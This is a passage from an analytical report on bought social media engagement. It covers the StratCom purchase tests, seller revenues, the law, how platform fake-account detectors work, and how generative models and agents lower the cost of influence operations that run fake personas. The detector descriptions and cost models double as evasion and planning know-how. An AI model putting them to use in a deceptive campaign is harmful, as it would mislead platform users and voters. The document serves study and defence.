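Between September and November 2025, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues published 126 non-political posts from 28 fake accounts on seven platforms and ordered engagement from ten sellers. They received 37,814 likes, 27,653 views, 17,553 comments and 16,025 shares, and identified 30,011 accounts that helped deliver them.

The total cost is unclear. The description of the experiment gives a price of €252, but the summary gives that figure as the cost of a separate advertising test, for which the researchers elsewhere report spending €130 and €121. The ten payments to sellers came to about $230, or roughly €200. If the true cost was between €200 and €252, each unit cost an average of 0.20 to 0.25 euro cents.

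Within 72 hours, sellers had delivered an average of 76.5% of what StratCom ordered, down from about 96% in 2024. Orders for TikTok and Instagram arrived fastest, mostly within two days, and orders for VKontakte slowest. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret slow delivery as a sign that platforms are blocking more. That may be part of the explanation, but some sellers deliver gradually on purpose, and StratCom used ten sellers in 2025 instead of six. The researchers also found that AI-generated posts received their engagement sooner than handmade ones on X and Instagram, but later on Facebook, YouTube and VKontakte.

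After five weeks, platforms had removed an average of 50.4% of the accounts that StratCom had identified, the highest rate since the tests began. In Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues' 2024 round, the rate was 15% after four weeks. The 2025 average gives every platform equal weight, so VKontakte raised it by removing 96% of the accounts, up from 2% in 2024. Without VKontakte, the average would be 43%.

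The engagement itself lasted longer than the accounts. The table gives its survival rate, the share that platforms still counted after four weeks.

| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | – | – | – | – | 100% | 55% |
| Instagram | 92% | 96% | 100% | 99% | 84% | 22% |
| Facebook | 97% | 99% | 99% | 93% | 79% | 39% |
| VKontakte | – | 100% | 100% | 99% | 70% | 96% |
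| TikTok | 100% | 85% | 97% | 100% | 68% or 83% | 4% |
| YouTube | 97% | 92% | 90% | 79% | 56% | 55% |
| X | 74% | 83% | 82% | 62% | 43% | 82% |

The report gives two figures for TikTok in 2025, 68.13% in a table and 83.13% in the text. The text also ranks TikTok behind Facebook and VKontakte, which makes sense only if 83.13% is correct. The simple average across all seven platforms is 72% with the lower figure and 74% with the higher one.

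About 80% of the engagement StratCom bought in 2019 survived, compared with 96% in 2021, 93% in 2022 and 86% in 2024. These totals depend on what the researchers ordered. In 2021, for example, 82% of the units were views, and without them the survival rate was 86%. The changes on individual platforms are more informative. The survival rate on YouTube fell in every round, and the rate on X has almost halved since 2021. Platforms are removing more than they used to, although differences between the sellers in each round may account for some of the change.

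Reporting fake accounts to the platforms had little effect. Five weeks after the purchase, the researchers reported a sample of the accounts and waited five days. Facebook removed nearly a quarter of those reported, the best result, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. X and VKontakte had already removed most of the fake accounts themselves, so the rest were presumably the hardest to recognise. These results were still better than those of 2024, when no platform removed more than 6%. When StratCom checked in 2024 on accounts it had reported in 2022, between 82% and 95% were still active on YouTube and TikTok, compared with 11% on X.

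StratCom also showed TikTok a sample of the posts whose numbers it had inflated. TikTok removed the fake engagement from those posts but left it on the others. TikTok could therefore act on fake engagement that someone pointed out, but its routine checks had missed it.

### Why removing accounts does not remove their likes

VKontakte removed 96% of the fake accounts, but 70% of the fake engagement remained. Bluesky removed more than half of the accounts and none of the engagement. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues observed that engagement from deleted accounts stayed in place. This is possible because a platform can store a post's totals separately from the accounts that liked it, so deleting an account doesn't lower those totals unless the platform also subtracts the account's past actions.

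A platform can also discount suspicious likes without closing the accounts behind them. TikTok removed only 4% of the accounts, but at least 17% of the engagement disappeared. This may be sensible if the platform is fairly sure a like is fake but less sure about the account, which may belong to a real person doing paid tasks.

The two rates also measure different things. Researchers can often see who wrote a comment but not who viewed a video, so they can identify the accounts behind only some of the engagement they bought.

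When a platform removes bought engagement, the buyer loses something they have already paid for. If it removes the accounts that supplied the engagement, the seller has to replace them before filling the next order, but replacements are cheap. If a seller pays 1.3 euro cents for an X account and uses it for 100 likes before X closes it, the account adds only 0.013 cents to the cost of each like.

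### The price of engagement that lasts

A buyer who wants engagement to last should compare prices per surviving unit. If *p* is the price per unit ordered, *d* the share that the seller delivers and *s* the survival rate, then each surviving unit costs *p* / (*d* × *s*).

Surfshark found that 1,000 shares cost $27 on X and $37 on Instagram. If sellers delivered every share but replaced none, and shares survived at each platform's average rate for all engagement in StratCom's experiment, 1,000 shares that lasted four weeks would cost $62 on X and $44 on Instagram. X would therefore be more expensive for a buyer who wants lasting shares, despite its lower list price. The price on X would rise to $83 if the seller delivered only three quarters of the order, and would return to $27 if the seller honoured a refill guarantee.

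X removed more of the engagement than any other platform, but by the same formula this multiplied the price of lasting engagement by only about 2.3. A platform would have to remove 90% of the engagement to multiply that price by ten.

Many buyers don't need bought engagement to last four weeks. Someone trying to influence a discussion of today's news needs high numbers for only a day or two. If X removed fake engagement at a constant rate, about 91% would remain after three days. X may remove more in the first few days, but the four-week survival rate probably still understates how useful bought engagement is to anyone interested only in the first hours.

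### What small, harmless purchases can show

Social media companies object that StratCom's purchases are too small to be a fair test. They told Bay and Fredheim that they concentrate on content likely to cause harm or have a large effect, and that larger orders would have triggered their defences. The 2025 experiment averaged fewer than 800 units per post, and the posts were deliberately harmless. Because hardly any real users would have seen them, user reports would have been rare.

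Bay and Fredheim reply that serious operators also stay small, by spreading their activity over time and across many posts and accounts. They add that commercial sellers use crude accounts that should be easy to detect, so a platform that misses them will probably miss a more careful operator too. They also cite leaked Facebook documents and earlier experiments conducted with American senators and European commissioners, which found similarly low removal rates. Those experiments are valuable because platforms should be watching politicians' accounts.

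The reply is convincing about operations made up of many small purchases. It doesn't establish what would happen to half a million likes on one political video, which would give the platform more reason to investigate and more data to examine. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues conceded in 2024 that their own experiment had probably escaped detection because it was small. The survival rates are therefore best understood as rates for small orders. They also don't measure whether bought engagement influences people, since StratCom designed the posts to avoid influencing anyone.

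### Fake engagement on advertisements

In 2025 StratCom also tested advertising on five platforms. The researchers bought fake accounts ready to place advertisements on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube. They found none on sale for X, so they set up an ordinary fake account for advertising there. They then advertised AI-generated posts and ordered fake comments on them.

After 72 hours, advertisements on Instagram had 340% of the comments StratCom had ordered, compared with about 25% on X, 21% on YouTube, less than 1% on Facebook and none on TikTok. Facebook and TikTok can evidently keep fake comments off advertisements, although both left most fake engagement on ordinary posts. They may check advertisements more carefully because advertisers pay for them, or the sellers may have had little practice with advertisements. One test isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

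The advertisements also brought 206,234 views and 200 likes for €130. StratCom paid the platforms rather than a panel, and the platforms showed the advertisements to their users, so most of the views presumably came from real people, even though the advertiser's identity was fake. The views cost 63 euro cents per 1,000, about ten times as much as fake views on X but about half the retail price of fake views on TikTok.

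The price of advertising matters for the argument that AI makes fake engagement dangerous, because an operator can pay a platform to show people a message for about the price of fake views, without relying on inflated numbers to attract an audience. Fake engagement is still useful for making a message look popular, which advertisements do poorly, since only about one ad view in a thousand produced a like.

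### Following the money

StratCom paid all ten sellers in cryptocurrency on a single day, and Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit tried to trace the payments. It could reliably follow only four. The other six went through payment companies that pool their customers' money, which hides where each payment goes next. For the four, investigators could also see other payments to the same address. StratCom's labels for these sellers indicate a region, not a confirmed location.

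| Seller | Period | Payments received | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RU1 | September 2023 to October 2025 | 681 | $265,261 | $10,202 |
| UK2 | July 2023 to October 2025 | 1,307 | $123,714 | $4,418 |
| US1 | April 2023 to October 2025 | 42 | $36,152 | $1,205 |
| UK1 | January to October 2025 | 77 | $7,808 | $781 |

These are the incomes of small businesses. RU1 received the most, $10,202 a month, which would barely pay the 10 to 30 employees that Bay and Fredheim describe as typical of the large sellers they follow. The true incomes may be considerably higher, because sellers can create another address in seconds and may accept other kinds of payment. But the totals are revenue, and resellers have to pass part of it to suppliers.

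RU1's income was high in 2024 and fell sharply after that year's elections. Political customers could explain this, but so could a switch to another address. The investigators couldn't see what the customers had ordered.

Claims that fake engagement is a billion-dollar industry are based on much weaker evidence. Fredheim and colleagues valued the 1.4 billion fake followers that TikTok removed in the second quarter of 2022 at €1.9 million or more. They noted that platforms had removed only about 5% of the engagement in their own experiment, so total sales were probably much larger. If the followers TikTok removed were 5% of all those sold, sales would have been €38 million that quarter, or about €150 million a year. The rest of the billion would have to come from other services and platforms, for which the researchers had no comparable data. The calculation also assumes that someone paid for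 every follower TikTok removed, although fake accounts may follow people just to look normal. Fredheim and colleagues say the data are too poor to establish the market's size.

Multiplying the average income of the four traced sellers by the 2,000 shops that Kalameyets and colleagues found gives about $100 million a year. This figure is no more reliable, because it counts the same money more than once when shops buy from each other and leaves out income that didn't pass through the traced addresses. But it shows that a market with thousands of sellers could be far smaller than a billion dollars. A market that small wouldn't be reassuring, because it would mean that buyers pay very little for a great deal of engagement.

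### The law on selling engagement

The FTC's *Trade Regulation Rule on the Use of Consumer Reviews and Testimonials* (2024) bans buying and selling fake indicators of social media influence. *What the FTC’s final rule means for fake indicators of social media* (2024), by the law firm BCLP, lists followers, views, likes, shares and comments among the indicators the rule covers. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, each violation can bring a civil penalty of up to $53,088, which is more than five years of UK1's recorded income.

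The Commission's first public enforcement under the rule was a set of warning letters. The FTC's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025) lists fake social media indicators as one of several prohibited practices. The rule is a serious threat to an American company that buys followers, but much less of one to a foreign seller paid in cryptocurrency.

The European Union's Digital Services Act mainly puts duties on platforms, and requires the largest to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Microtargeted propaganda by foreign actors* (2025) quotes the preamble of the Act as originally proposed, which lists fake accounts and bots as examples of intentional manipulation of a service. Kalameyets and colleagues conclude that the legal duties concerning engagement shops remain unclear. They say that the Act could close this gap but that regulators haven't yet issued the necessary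 guidance.

StratCom's results don't show whether the Act has helped. In 2024 Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues speculated that European rules had little effect on whether platforms detected their purchases. Platforms removed more in 2025, but one of the largest improvements was on VKontakte, a Russian network that has little reason to follow European policy.

Consumer law reaches buyers and sellers more directly. ACM's *Influencers stop using fake likes and fake followers* describes how the Dutch consumer authority confronted six influencers in late 2021 and warned tens of thousands of other buyers in early 2022. The six stopped, and sellers the authority had approached agreed not to supply businesses or influencers. The authority treats fake likes as misleading when someone uses them to sell or recommend a product, but not when they are for personal, non-commercial use. The American rule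 also covers only commercial purposes, so both approaches protect shoppers better than voters.

Sanctions may restrict some sellers where consumer law doesn't. RU1 received payments at an address hosted by a major cryptocurrency exchange, and the European Union prohibits companies under its jurisdiction from providing such services to Russian residents. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues say the exchange may have breached this ban, depending on which of its companies held the address and who owned it. Earlier Western sanctions, imposed over the invasion of Ukraine, had not stopped the trade by autumn 2022, when Fredheim and colleagues found that customers could still pay for fake engagement with Visa and Apple Pay.

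## How platforms detect fake accounts and fake engagement

Fake accounts that serve many customers leave patterns that are hard to hide, and platforms can find many of them. This raises the price of fake engagement, but not by enough to deter most buyers, so premise 3 largely holds. Platforms also can't safely delete every account a detector flags, because most users are real and even an accurate detector flags many real people.

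According to MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook uses machine learning to detect fake accounts*, Facebook first tries to block fake accounts before they become active, using hand-written rules and machine learning. It then uses other methods to look for the accounts that got through, based on what they do and whom they are connected to. *Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) reports that Facebook removed 1.3 billion abusive accounts in the last quarter of 2020, most within minutes of registration. The systems described below date from 2012 to 2021, and Facebook has kept the exact settings of its own systems secret.

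### Trust from known real accounts

Fake accounts can befriend each other at will, but real people are slower to accept them as friends. *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, presents SybilRank, which uses this difference to rank accounts by how likely they are to be fake.

1. Staff inspect a few accounts by hand and give an equal share of "trust" to each one that proves to be real.
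2. In each round, every account divides all its trust equally among its friends. The new trust of an account *v* is the sum of *T*(*u*) / deg(*u*) over its friends *u*, where *T*(*u*) is a friend's previous trust and deg(*u*) is the number of friends that friend has.
3. The program stops after roughly log *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of accounts.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the results. The accounts at the bottom are the most suspicious.

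The program has to stop early because trust slowly spreads to the fake accounts through their few friendships with real ones. In an example with five real accounts and four fakes, the researchers placed 648 units of trust on two of the real accounts. After four rounds, the fakes held only 98 units between them. After more than 50 rounds, an account's trust depended only on its number of friends and no longer distinguished the fakes from the real accounts.

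Cao and colleagues tested SybilRank at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, with 11 million users. Nearly all of the 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. Only about 5% of the accounts that users reported were fake. Cao and colleagues still advised against suspending accounts automatically, because a fake account with many real friends can rank high and a real user with few connections can rank low.

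The method fails if fakes make many real friends. *Íntegro* (2017) points out that attackers can do this with simple social engineering. The system it describes predicts which real users are likely to befriend fakes and gives their friendships less weight. Boshmaf (2016) reports that at Tuenti, Íntegro's precision (the share of flagged accounts that were fake) was up to ten times SybilRank's. Precision can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's must have been around 10% or lower in that comparison, far below the 90% in the original test.

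New accounts are another weakness, since even real newcomers have few friends. According to *Friend or Faux* (2020), evaluations of such methods often left out anyone who had joined in the previous one to six months, which is long enough for a fake account to serve its purpose. Later methods also use known fakes. *Graph-based Fake Account Detection* (2025), a survey of the field, describes one called SybilWalk. It scores each account by the probability that a random walk from friend to friend, starting at that account, reaches a known fake before a known real account. Accounts that score above 0.5 are classified as fake.

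SybilRank is of limited use against bought engagement because it relies on friendships that both sides have accepted. Anyone can like a public post or follow a public account, so neither is evidence that the recipient trusts the account it came from.

### Accounts that act together

A Facebook user can like a page only once, so a seller needs many accounts to fill one order and has to reuse them for the next. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) looks for the lockstep behaviour that results. It flags a group of at least *n* accounts that liked the same *m* pages if the likes on each page all fell within a time window of length 2Δ*t*. Each page has its own window, so the program can still flag accounts that liked one page in January and the next in July. A looser version also catches accounts that match the group on most but not all of the pages.

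Checking every combination of accounts and pages would take too long, so CopyCatch starts from a few likes and improves a group of accounts and pages in two alternating steps. It first keeps the pages fixed and moves each time window to cover more accounts. It then keeps the windows fixed and swaps in pages that cover more of those accounts' likes. It repeats both steps until the group stops growing, and runs the search from many starting points at once.

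The limits restrict a seller more than a cap on each account would. Beutel and colleagues give an example in which *n* is 20 accounts, *m* is 5 pages and the window is one week, though Facebook didn't use these settings. Suppose a seller has 1,000 accounts and 100 customers. All the accounts can like the first four pages, but after that no page can receive more than 19 likes in a week. The seller can therefore deliver 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 likes at once, instead of 100,000. A cleverer plan might deliver more, but finding the best one depends on a problem in graph theory that Kazimierz Zarankiewicz posed in 1951 and that was still unsolved in 2013.

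Facebook staff investigated 22 randomly chosen groups of accounts that CopyCatch had flagged, and all had produced likes by deceit. Only five of the groups consisted of fake accounts. Most of the others consisted of accounts of real people with malicious browser extensions, and a few of accounts whose passwords had been stolen. Facebook removed some of each account's likes from the previous month and blocked it from liking pages for the next month, rather than deleting all the accounts, which would have punished the victims.

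*Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) extended the idea to repeatable actions, such as logging in or uploading photographs. Its system, SynchroTrap, records each action as an account, a time and a "constraint", which is either the target of the action or the internet address it came from. Two accounts' actions match if they have the same constraint and happen within, for example, an hour of each other. The similarity of two accounts is the number of matches divided by the total number of actions they took, counting each matched pair as one action. If two accounts take ten actions each and six match, their similarity is 6 / (10 + 10 − 6), or 0.43. SynchroTrap links every pair of accounts above a chosen similarity and treats any large group of linked accounts as malicious.

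The method relies on the fact that attackers have a limited number of machines and addresses and must meet their customers' deadlines. They can make their accounts look less alike by spreading the work out, but then they need more equipment or their customers have to wait.

In August 2013, SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security team checked a sample and confirmed that 99.0% of those caught through page likes and 99.7% of those caught through Instagram follows were malicious. These figures don't measure how many fake accounts SynchroTrap missed. It flags only groups of accounts above a certain size, so it may miss a small order spread over many accounts. This is consistent with the high survival rates of StratCom's small purchases.

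### Dense blocks of likes

Besides timing, another sign of a shared workforce is an unusually dense block of likes, which forms when the same accounts serve the same customers. *FRAUDAR* (Hooi, Song and colleagues, 2016) measures the density of a group of accounts and pages by dividing the number of likes inside the group by the number of accounts and pages in it.

Suppose four fake accounts each like the same four pages, which have paid for likes. Six real users each like two of six ordinary pages, so every ordinary page has two likes. Density is the number of likes divided by the total number of accounts and pages. It is 2 for the fake accounts and the pages they like (16/8), 1 for the real users and their pages (12/12), and 1.4 for the whole graph (28/20).

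FRAUDAR starts with the whole graph and repeatedly removes the account or page with the fewest remaining likes. It records the density after every removal and returns the densest group it has seen. In this example it removes all the real users and ordinary pages first, and the density rises to 2. Removing one more account leaves 12 likes among seven accounts and pages, a density of 1.7, so the program returns exactly the fake block. In larger graphs it may miss the densest group, but Hooi and colleagues prove that the group it returns is always at least half as dense.

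Now suppose the fake accounts try to look normal by also liking three ordinary pages each. They spread these likes so that every ordinary page receives two.

| | Paid likes only | With ordinary likes mixed in |
|---|---|---|
| Density of the fake block | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Density of the whole graph | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Share of a fake account's likes that go to paying pages | 100% | 57% |
| Overlap between two fake accounts' likes | 100% | 56% |

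The fake block is as dense as before because the extra likes fall outside it. But the rest of the graph is now just as dense, so the block no longer stands out.

Hooi and colleagues therefore give less weight to likes on popular pages. A like on a page with *d* likes has a weight of 1 / log(*d* + 5). This wouldn't help in the example, where every page now has four likes, but fake accounts that want to look normal often like popular pages. If the six ordinary pages had 1,000 likes each, a like on one of them would have a weight of 0.14, compared with 0.46 for a like on a paying page (using natural logarithms). The fake block would then score 0.91, and adding the six popular pages would lower the score to 0.64, so the block would stand out again. Fake accounts can't lower the block's score by liking other pages, because the weights inside it depend only on how many likes the paying pages have.

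In a 2009 copy of Twitter's follower network, with 41.7 million users, FRAUDAR found 4,031 accounts that followed, on average, 68% of the accounts in a group of 4,313. In a sample of these followers, 57% were fraudulent, deleted or suspended, compared with 12% of randomly chosen users. Many of the rest may also have been fake, but the sample doesn't establish that. Groups of real users can also be densely connected, and FRAUDAR is unlikely to detect a fake group that is much less dense than the densest real one.

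Bought followers form different patterns depending on the service that supplies them. For *The Many Faces of Link Fraud* (2017), Shah, Lamba and colleagues bought Twitter followers from eight services. Four also offered free followers to people who handed over their login details, and used those people's accounts to fill paid orders. The followers these four sold often followed each other, with 6% to 7% of all possible links between them in place. The other four services used accounts that almost never followed each other. A detector that looked only for tightly connected followers would have missed these accounts, although they could still form a dense block with the customers they shared.

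### Learning from an account's neighbours

Facebook's Deep Entity Classification (DEC) calculates more than 20,000 features for each account, many of them from the behaviour of the account's friends and their friends. Xu and colleagues argue that these friend-based features are much harder to fake than an account's own profile. A seller can decide how many friend requests a fake account sends, for example, but not how many its real friends send. The seller could try to add many real friends, but strangers reject many requests sent in bulk, and Facebook can also detect those rejections.

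A model with so many features needs more training examples than people can label by hand, so Facebook trained DEC in two stages. It first trained a neural network on a large number of accounts, using labels from simpler rules that were often incorrect. It then used the output of the network's last internal layer as a short summary of each account, and trained a second model on these summaries with a small number of labels from human reviewers.

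Over two years, DEC led Facebook to act against hundreds of millions of accounts. Xu and colleagues estimate that it reduced the number of abusive accounts by 27% beyond what other defences had achieved, and they saw no sign of attackers adapting to it. The 27% figure depends on Facebook's own estimate of how many abusive accounts remained, and it covers hijacked accounts as well as fake ones.

### Checks on views

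Views are harder to check because many sites let people watch without logging in. A logged-out view isn't tied to an account with friends, followers or a history, so the platform has to judge it by how long it lasted, which device and internet address it came from, and whether the same device keeps returning.

SynchroTrap's approach could be adapted to views by grouping them by IP address. But an address shared by many viewers isn't proof of fraud. On a single day, Cao and colleagues saw more than 100,000 people log in to Facebook from each of a few addresses, which may have belonged to mobile operators or other large networks. A worker paid to watch a video to the end on their own phone would pass all these checks.

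### Why accurate detectors flag real people

With a given classifier, the rarer fake accounts are, the more often a flagged account turns out to be real. If a share *p* of accounts is fake, and the classifier catches a share *s* of the fakes and wrongly flags a share *f* of the real accounts, its precision (the share of flagged accounts that are fake) is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). The table applies this formula to a million accounts and a classifier that is right about 99% of fake accounts and 99% of real ones.

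| Fake accounts per million | Fakes flagged | Real users flagged | Share of flagged accounts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 49,500 | 9,500 | 16% |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |

The first row matches Facebook's estimate, reported by Xu and colleagues, that 5% of its monthly users were abusive accounts. On a network of two billion accounts, the classifier would flag 19 million real people. The other rows are more realistic when earlier defences have removed the obvious fakes, or when investigators are looking for the accounts of one operation.

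Many classifiers are less accurate than this. For *Followers or Phantoms*, Aggarwal and Kumaraguru (2014) bought Twitter followers and noticed that they kept unfollowing and refollowing the researchers' accounts. Of 1,090 followers from one seller, 928 did so at least once. A classifier built on such behaviour was right 88.2% of the time. If 5% of accounts were fake, and the classifier were equally accurate for real and fake accounts, 72% of the accounts it flagged would be real.

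Kozlov, Yuen and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Changes to Fake Account Verification Systems*, write that even a system with 99% precision would wrongly identify hundreds of thousands of Facebook users as fake every day. That is plausible, since Facebook was removing about 14 million accounts a day in late 2020, and 1% of those is 140,000.

Facebook asks many suspected fake accounts to solve a puzzle, confirm a phone number or show identification. These checks take a real user a few minutes, but a seller has to pay to get each account past them. Some accounts get through because they have little activity to judge. Facebook's reviewers label an account "empty" if it hasn't done enough to be classified, and Kozlov and colleagues note that attackers may create such accounts in bulk and sell them months later.

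Not counting a suspicious like harms a real user even less, because they may never notice. Suppose that deleting a real person's account does 50 times as much harm as leaving a fake one up. The platform should then delete an account only if it is more than 98% sure that the account is fake. If ignoring a genuine like does only as much harm as counting a fake one, the platform needs to be just over 50% sure that the like is fake. It can therefore discount engagement from many accounts that it wouldn't be justified in deleting. That may be why TikTok removed more of StratCom's bought engagement than of the accounts behind it.

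### What generative models change

A like contains no text or picture, so generative models can't do much to disguise a fake one. They can do more to disguise fake comments and the profiles behind fake likes.

Repeated text has become a much less useful signal, because a language model can write a thousand comments that make the same point in different words. Stolen photographs are also a less useful signal now. Investigators can expose one by finding the original, but this doesn't work on a newly generated face.

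Timing, devices and shared targets should remain more useful for detection than what the accounts write. A customer who wants 1,000 likes by Friday needs 1,000 accounts to act on the same post by Friday, however well those accounts write. A language model doesn't provide more phones or internet addresses. But a seller that can maintain more accounts cheaply can use each one less often, which makes shared targets harder to spot.

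How well friendships reveal fake accounts depends on how readily real users befriend AI-run ones. If an AI-run account converses well, real users may accept it as a friend, and each such friendship lets trust flow to the fakes. Cao and colleagues proved that the number of fakes SybilRank places above real users is at most proportional to the number of these friendships, so if AI doubled the friendships, the limit would double too.

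Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues relied on Cyabra, a company that sells fake-account detection, for evidence of how fake accounts have changed. Cyabra compared fake accounts from 2018–2023 with fake accounts from 2024–2025 on X, Facebook, TikTok and VKontakte. The older accounts posted repetitive text in large volumes, relied on hashtags and mostly interacted with each other. The newer ones posted less and interacted more with real people. They replied to posts by journalists, influencers and politicians with comments that fitted the conversation, and those people's audiences then saw the comments.

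If Cyabra is right, the change weakens some of the methods above, because accounts that interact less with each other form looser networks. Comments on a famous person's post are also poor evidence of coordination, since thousands of real people comment there too. FRAUDAR is designed to give such targets less weight.

Cyabra examined 3,622 profiles discussing the Russian drones that entered Polish airspace in September 2025 and classified 22% as fake. It described the fake profiles' posts as varied and multilingual but coordinated in timing, which suggests that timing still helps to expose fake accounts whose posts are well written.

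One reason for caution is that Cyabra profits if customers believe that fake accounts are becoming harder to detect. Its own analysts checked the results, and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues give no error rate. If Cyabra's software caught every fake but wrongly flagged 5% of real users, the true share of fakes in the Polish case would be about 18%. The comparison also includes only accounts that Cyabra detected, so it can't show how many newer fakes escaped detection. Better writing doesn't prove that a model wrote the comments either, since skilled people could have written them.

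In 2025, StratCom set up a workflow in which AI models wrote posts, made pictures and videos for a consistent character, and published them without human help. The workflow succeeded on all seven platforms. About two months after the experiment began, Bluesky removed all of StratCom's posting accounts and X removed two of four, citing inauthentic behaviour. The platforms therefore let automated AI content through at first, but the experiment involved few accounts and didn't test whether they could hold conversations undetected. A fuller independent test would mix accounts run by language models with real ones and measure how many a detector found.

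Researchers outside the platforms can't see devices or internet addresses, which limits their ability to detect fake accounts. The public record is also incomplete, because an account can delete much of the evidence before researchers collect it. Torres-Lugo and colleagues compared estimates of deletions based on public tweet counts with Twitter's complete deletion notices. The estimates were 45% too low on average.

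### How much detection adds to the price

CopyCatch's example limits allow a rough estimate of what good detection would cost a seller. If *m* is five pages, a large group of accounts can fill only four orders together before the program catches it. At StratCom's average price of 8.6 euro cents for a Facebook account, the accounts would cost the seller at least 2.15 cents per like, compared with less than a tenth of a cent if each account could be used for 100 orders. Detection would raise the account cost per like 25-fold, but the accounts for 1,000 likes would still cost only €21.50.

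Panels have sold 1,000 likes for much less than that, so their suppliers probably either reuse accounts more than the example limits allow or get accounts for less.

Facebook could set stricter limits, but it would flag more real people, because friends with similar tastes may well like the same two or three pages in the same week. Deleting accounts also has a limited effect on the price of fake likes. Even if a platform deleted every fake account right after its first like but left the like up, the accounts needed for 1,000 likes would cost €86 on Facebook and €8 on Instagram. To raise the price further, the platform would have to make accounts more expensive to create or remove the likes.

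## What generative models make cheaper, and what they do not

Generative models can greatly reduce the cost of an influence operation that holds conversations, but they barely change the cost of one that buys views. Premise 4 is therefore true of some operations and not others, depending on how much of the budget went to writing and to the people who managed the accounts.

### A limit on the savings

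An operation that uses fake engagement has five kinds of cost: accounts, content to post from them, upkeep, amplification, and replacing whatever the platform detects and removes. Upkeep is the work of running the accounts, such as choosing which posts to reply to, answering messages and passing the platform's checks. Amplification is the engagement that the operator buys.

If content makes up a share *s* of the total cost and becomes *k* times cheaper while other costs stay the same, the new total is 1 − *s* + *s*/*k* of the old one. However large *k* becomes, the total can't fall below 1 − *s* of its old value. Computer engineers know this formula as Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a program runs when only one part of it speeds up.

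The table applies the formula to two invented month-long operations on X. One posts ten messages and buys 100,000 views for each. The other runs 100 personas, each of which has 1,000 bought followers and posts ten replies a day. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023) estimates that a short post cost Russian propaganda firms $0.44 on average, and the example uses this figure for human writing. Prices for accounts, views and followers come from StratCom and Surfshark, and the rates at which X removes accounts and views come from StratCom. The example also assumes that two full-time supervisors manage the personas, that a model writes a reply for one cent, and that agents would cut the cost of upkeep by the same factor as models cut the cost of writing.

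| | Bought views | Personas, people write | Personas, a model writes | Personas, agents also do the upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | $0.15 | $2 | $2 | $2 |
| Content | $4.40 | $13,200 | $300 | $300 |
| Upkeep | $5.50 | $1,750 | $1,750 | $40 |
| Amplification | $74 | $1,700 | $1,700 | $1,700 |
| Losses to detection | $7 | $1,400 | $1,400 | $1,400 |
| Total | $91 | $18,052 | $5,152 | $3,442 |

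Content is 5% of the first operation's cost, so its operator would save less than five dollars even if the writing were free. In the second operation, content makes up 73% of the cost. That operation's total cost falls to 29% of the original when a model writes the replies, and to 19% when agents also replace the supervisors.

Followers and replacements then make up nine tenths of the remaining cost, so detection matters more to the budget of an automated operation. Doubling the losses would add 41% to the cost of the version run by agents, compared with 8% for the one run by people.

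When a platform removes a persona, the operator also loses the relationships that persona had built. The example leaves these out, and no price list covers them. The formula also applies to an operator who keeps doing the same thing with cheaper content, but an operator who gets content almost free may use far more of it, which can reduce the other costs too.

### What forecasters expected in 2023

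For *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*, Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) drew on an October 2021 workshop of 30 experts. They expected cheaper text to attract more propagandists, make campaigns easier to scale and allow new tactics such as one-to-one conversations with chatbots. They also expected investigators to find fewer campaigns by spotting copied and pasted text.

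According to Goldstein and colleagues, a propagandist needs a capable model to exist, access to that model, a way to distribute its output, and a susceptible audience. The first two were still uncertain when the experts met, and the paper listed whether easy-to-use text generation tools would become public as a critical unknown. ChatGPT came out shortly before the paper was published. The first two conditions are now met for anyone, so the debate about AI and influence has moved to the last two. Fake accounts and bought engagement help with distribution, but they can't make an audience susceptible.

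Musser estimated the savings. Job advertisements and news reports suggested that Russian propaganda workers earned $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and wrote 5 to 25 posts in that time, which works out to $0.06 to $1.91 per post. A language model could write one for $0.0006 to $0.024. But Musser assumed that in most campaigns a person would still check every post before it went out.

Let *w* be the hourly wage, *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, *α* how many times faster a person can check a post than write one, *c* the model's charge per post and *p* the share of its posts that are usable. A model then saves money if

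(*w*/(*αL*) + *c*) / *p* < *w*/*L*.

At the midpoints of Musser's ranges, a person earns $5.47 an hour and writes 15 posts in that time, so each post costs 36 cents. Checking a model's post is six times faster than writing one, so it costs six cents, and generating the post adds another cent. If three quarters of the posts are usable, each usable post costs about nine cents. Across the full ranges, a model saved money on average once a quarter of its posts were usable. When three quarters were usable, it cut content costs by about 67%, or $3 million over a campaign of ten million posts, with a 95% range from $430,000 to $9.4 million.

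The most outdated assumption is that a person reviews each draft. Cheaper models alone would have changed little, because only one of the seven cents spent on each draft went to the model. In the 100-persona example, a 67% saving on content would reduce the total cost to 51% of the original, compared with 29% when nobody checks the replies. Early models needed checking. Musser mentions networks of Twitter accounts that had posted ChatGPT's standard refusal, which suggested that no one was reading the output. Newer models make fewer such mistakes, and agents can carry out long tasks with little supervision, so an operator who can tolerate an occasional bad post no longer needs a reviewer.

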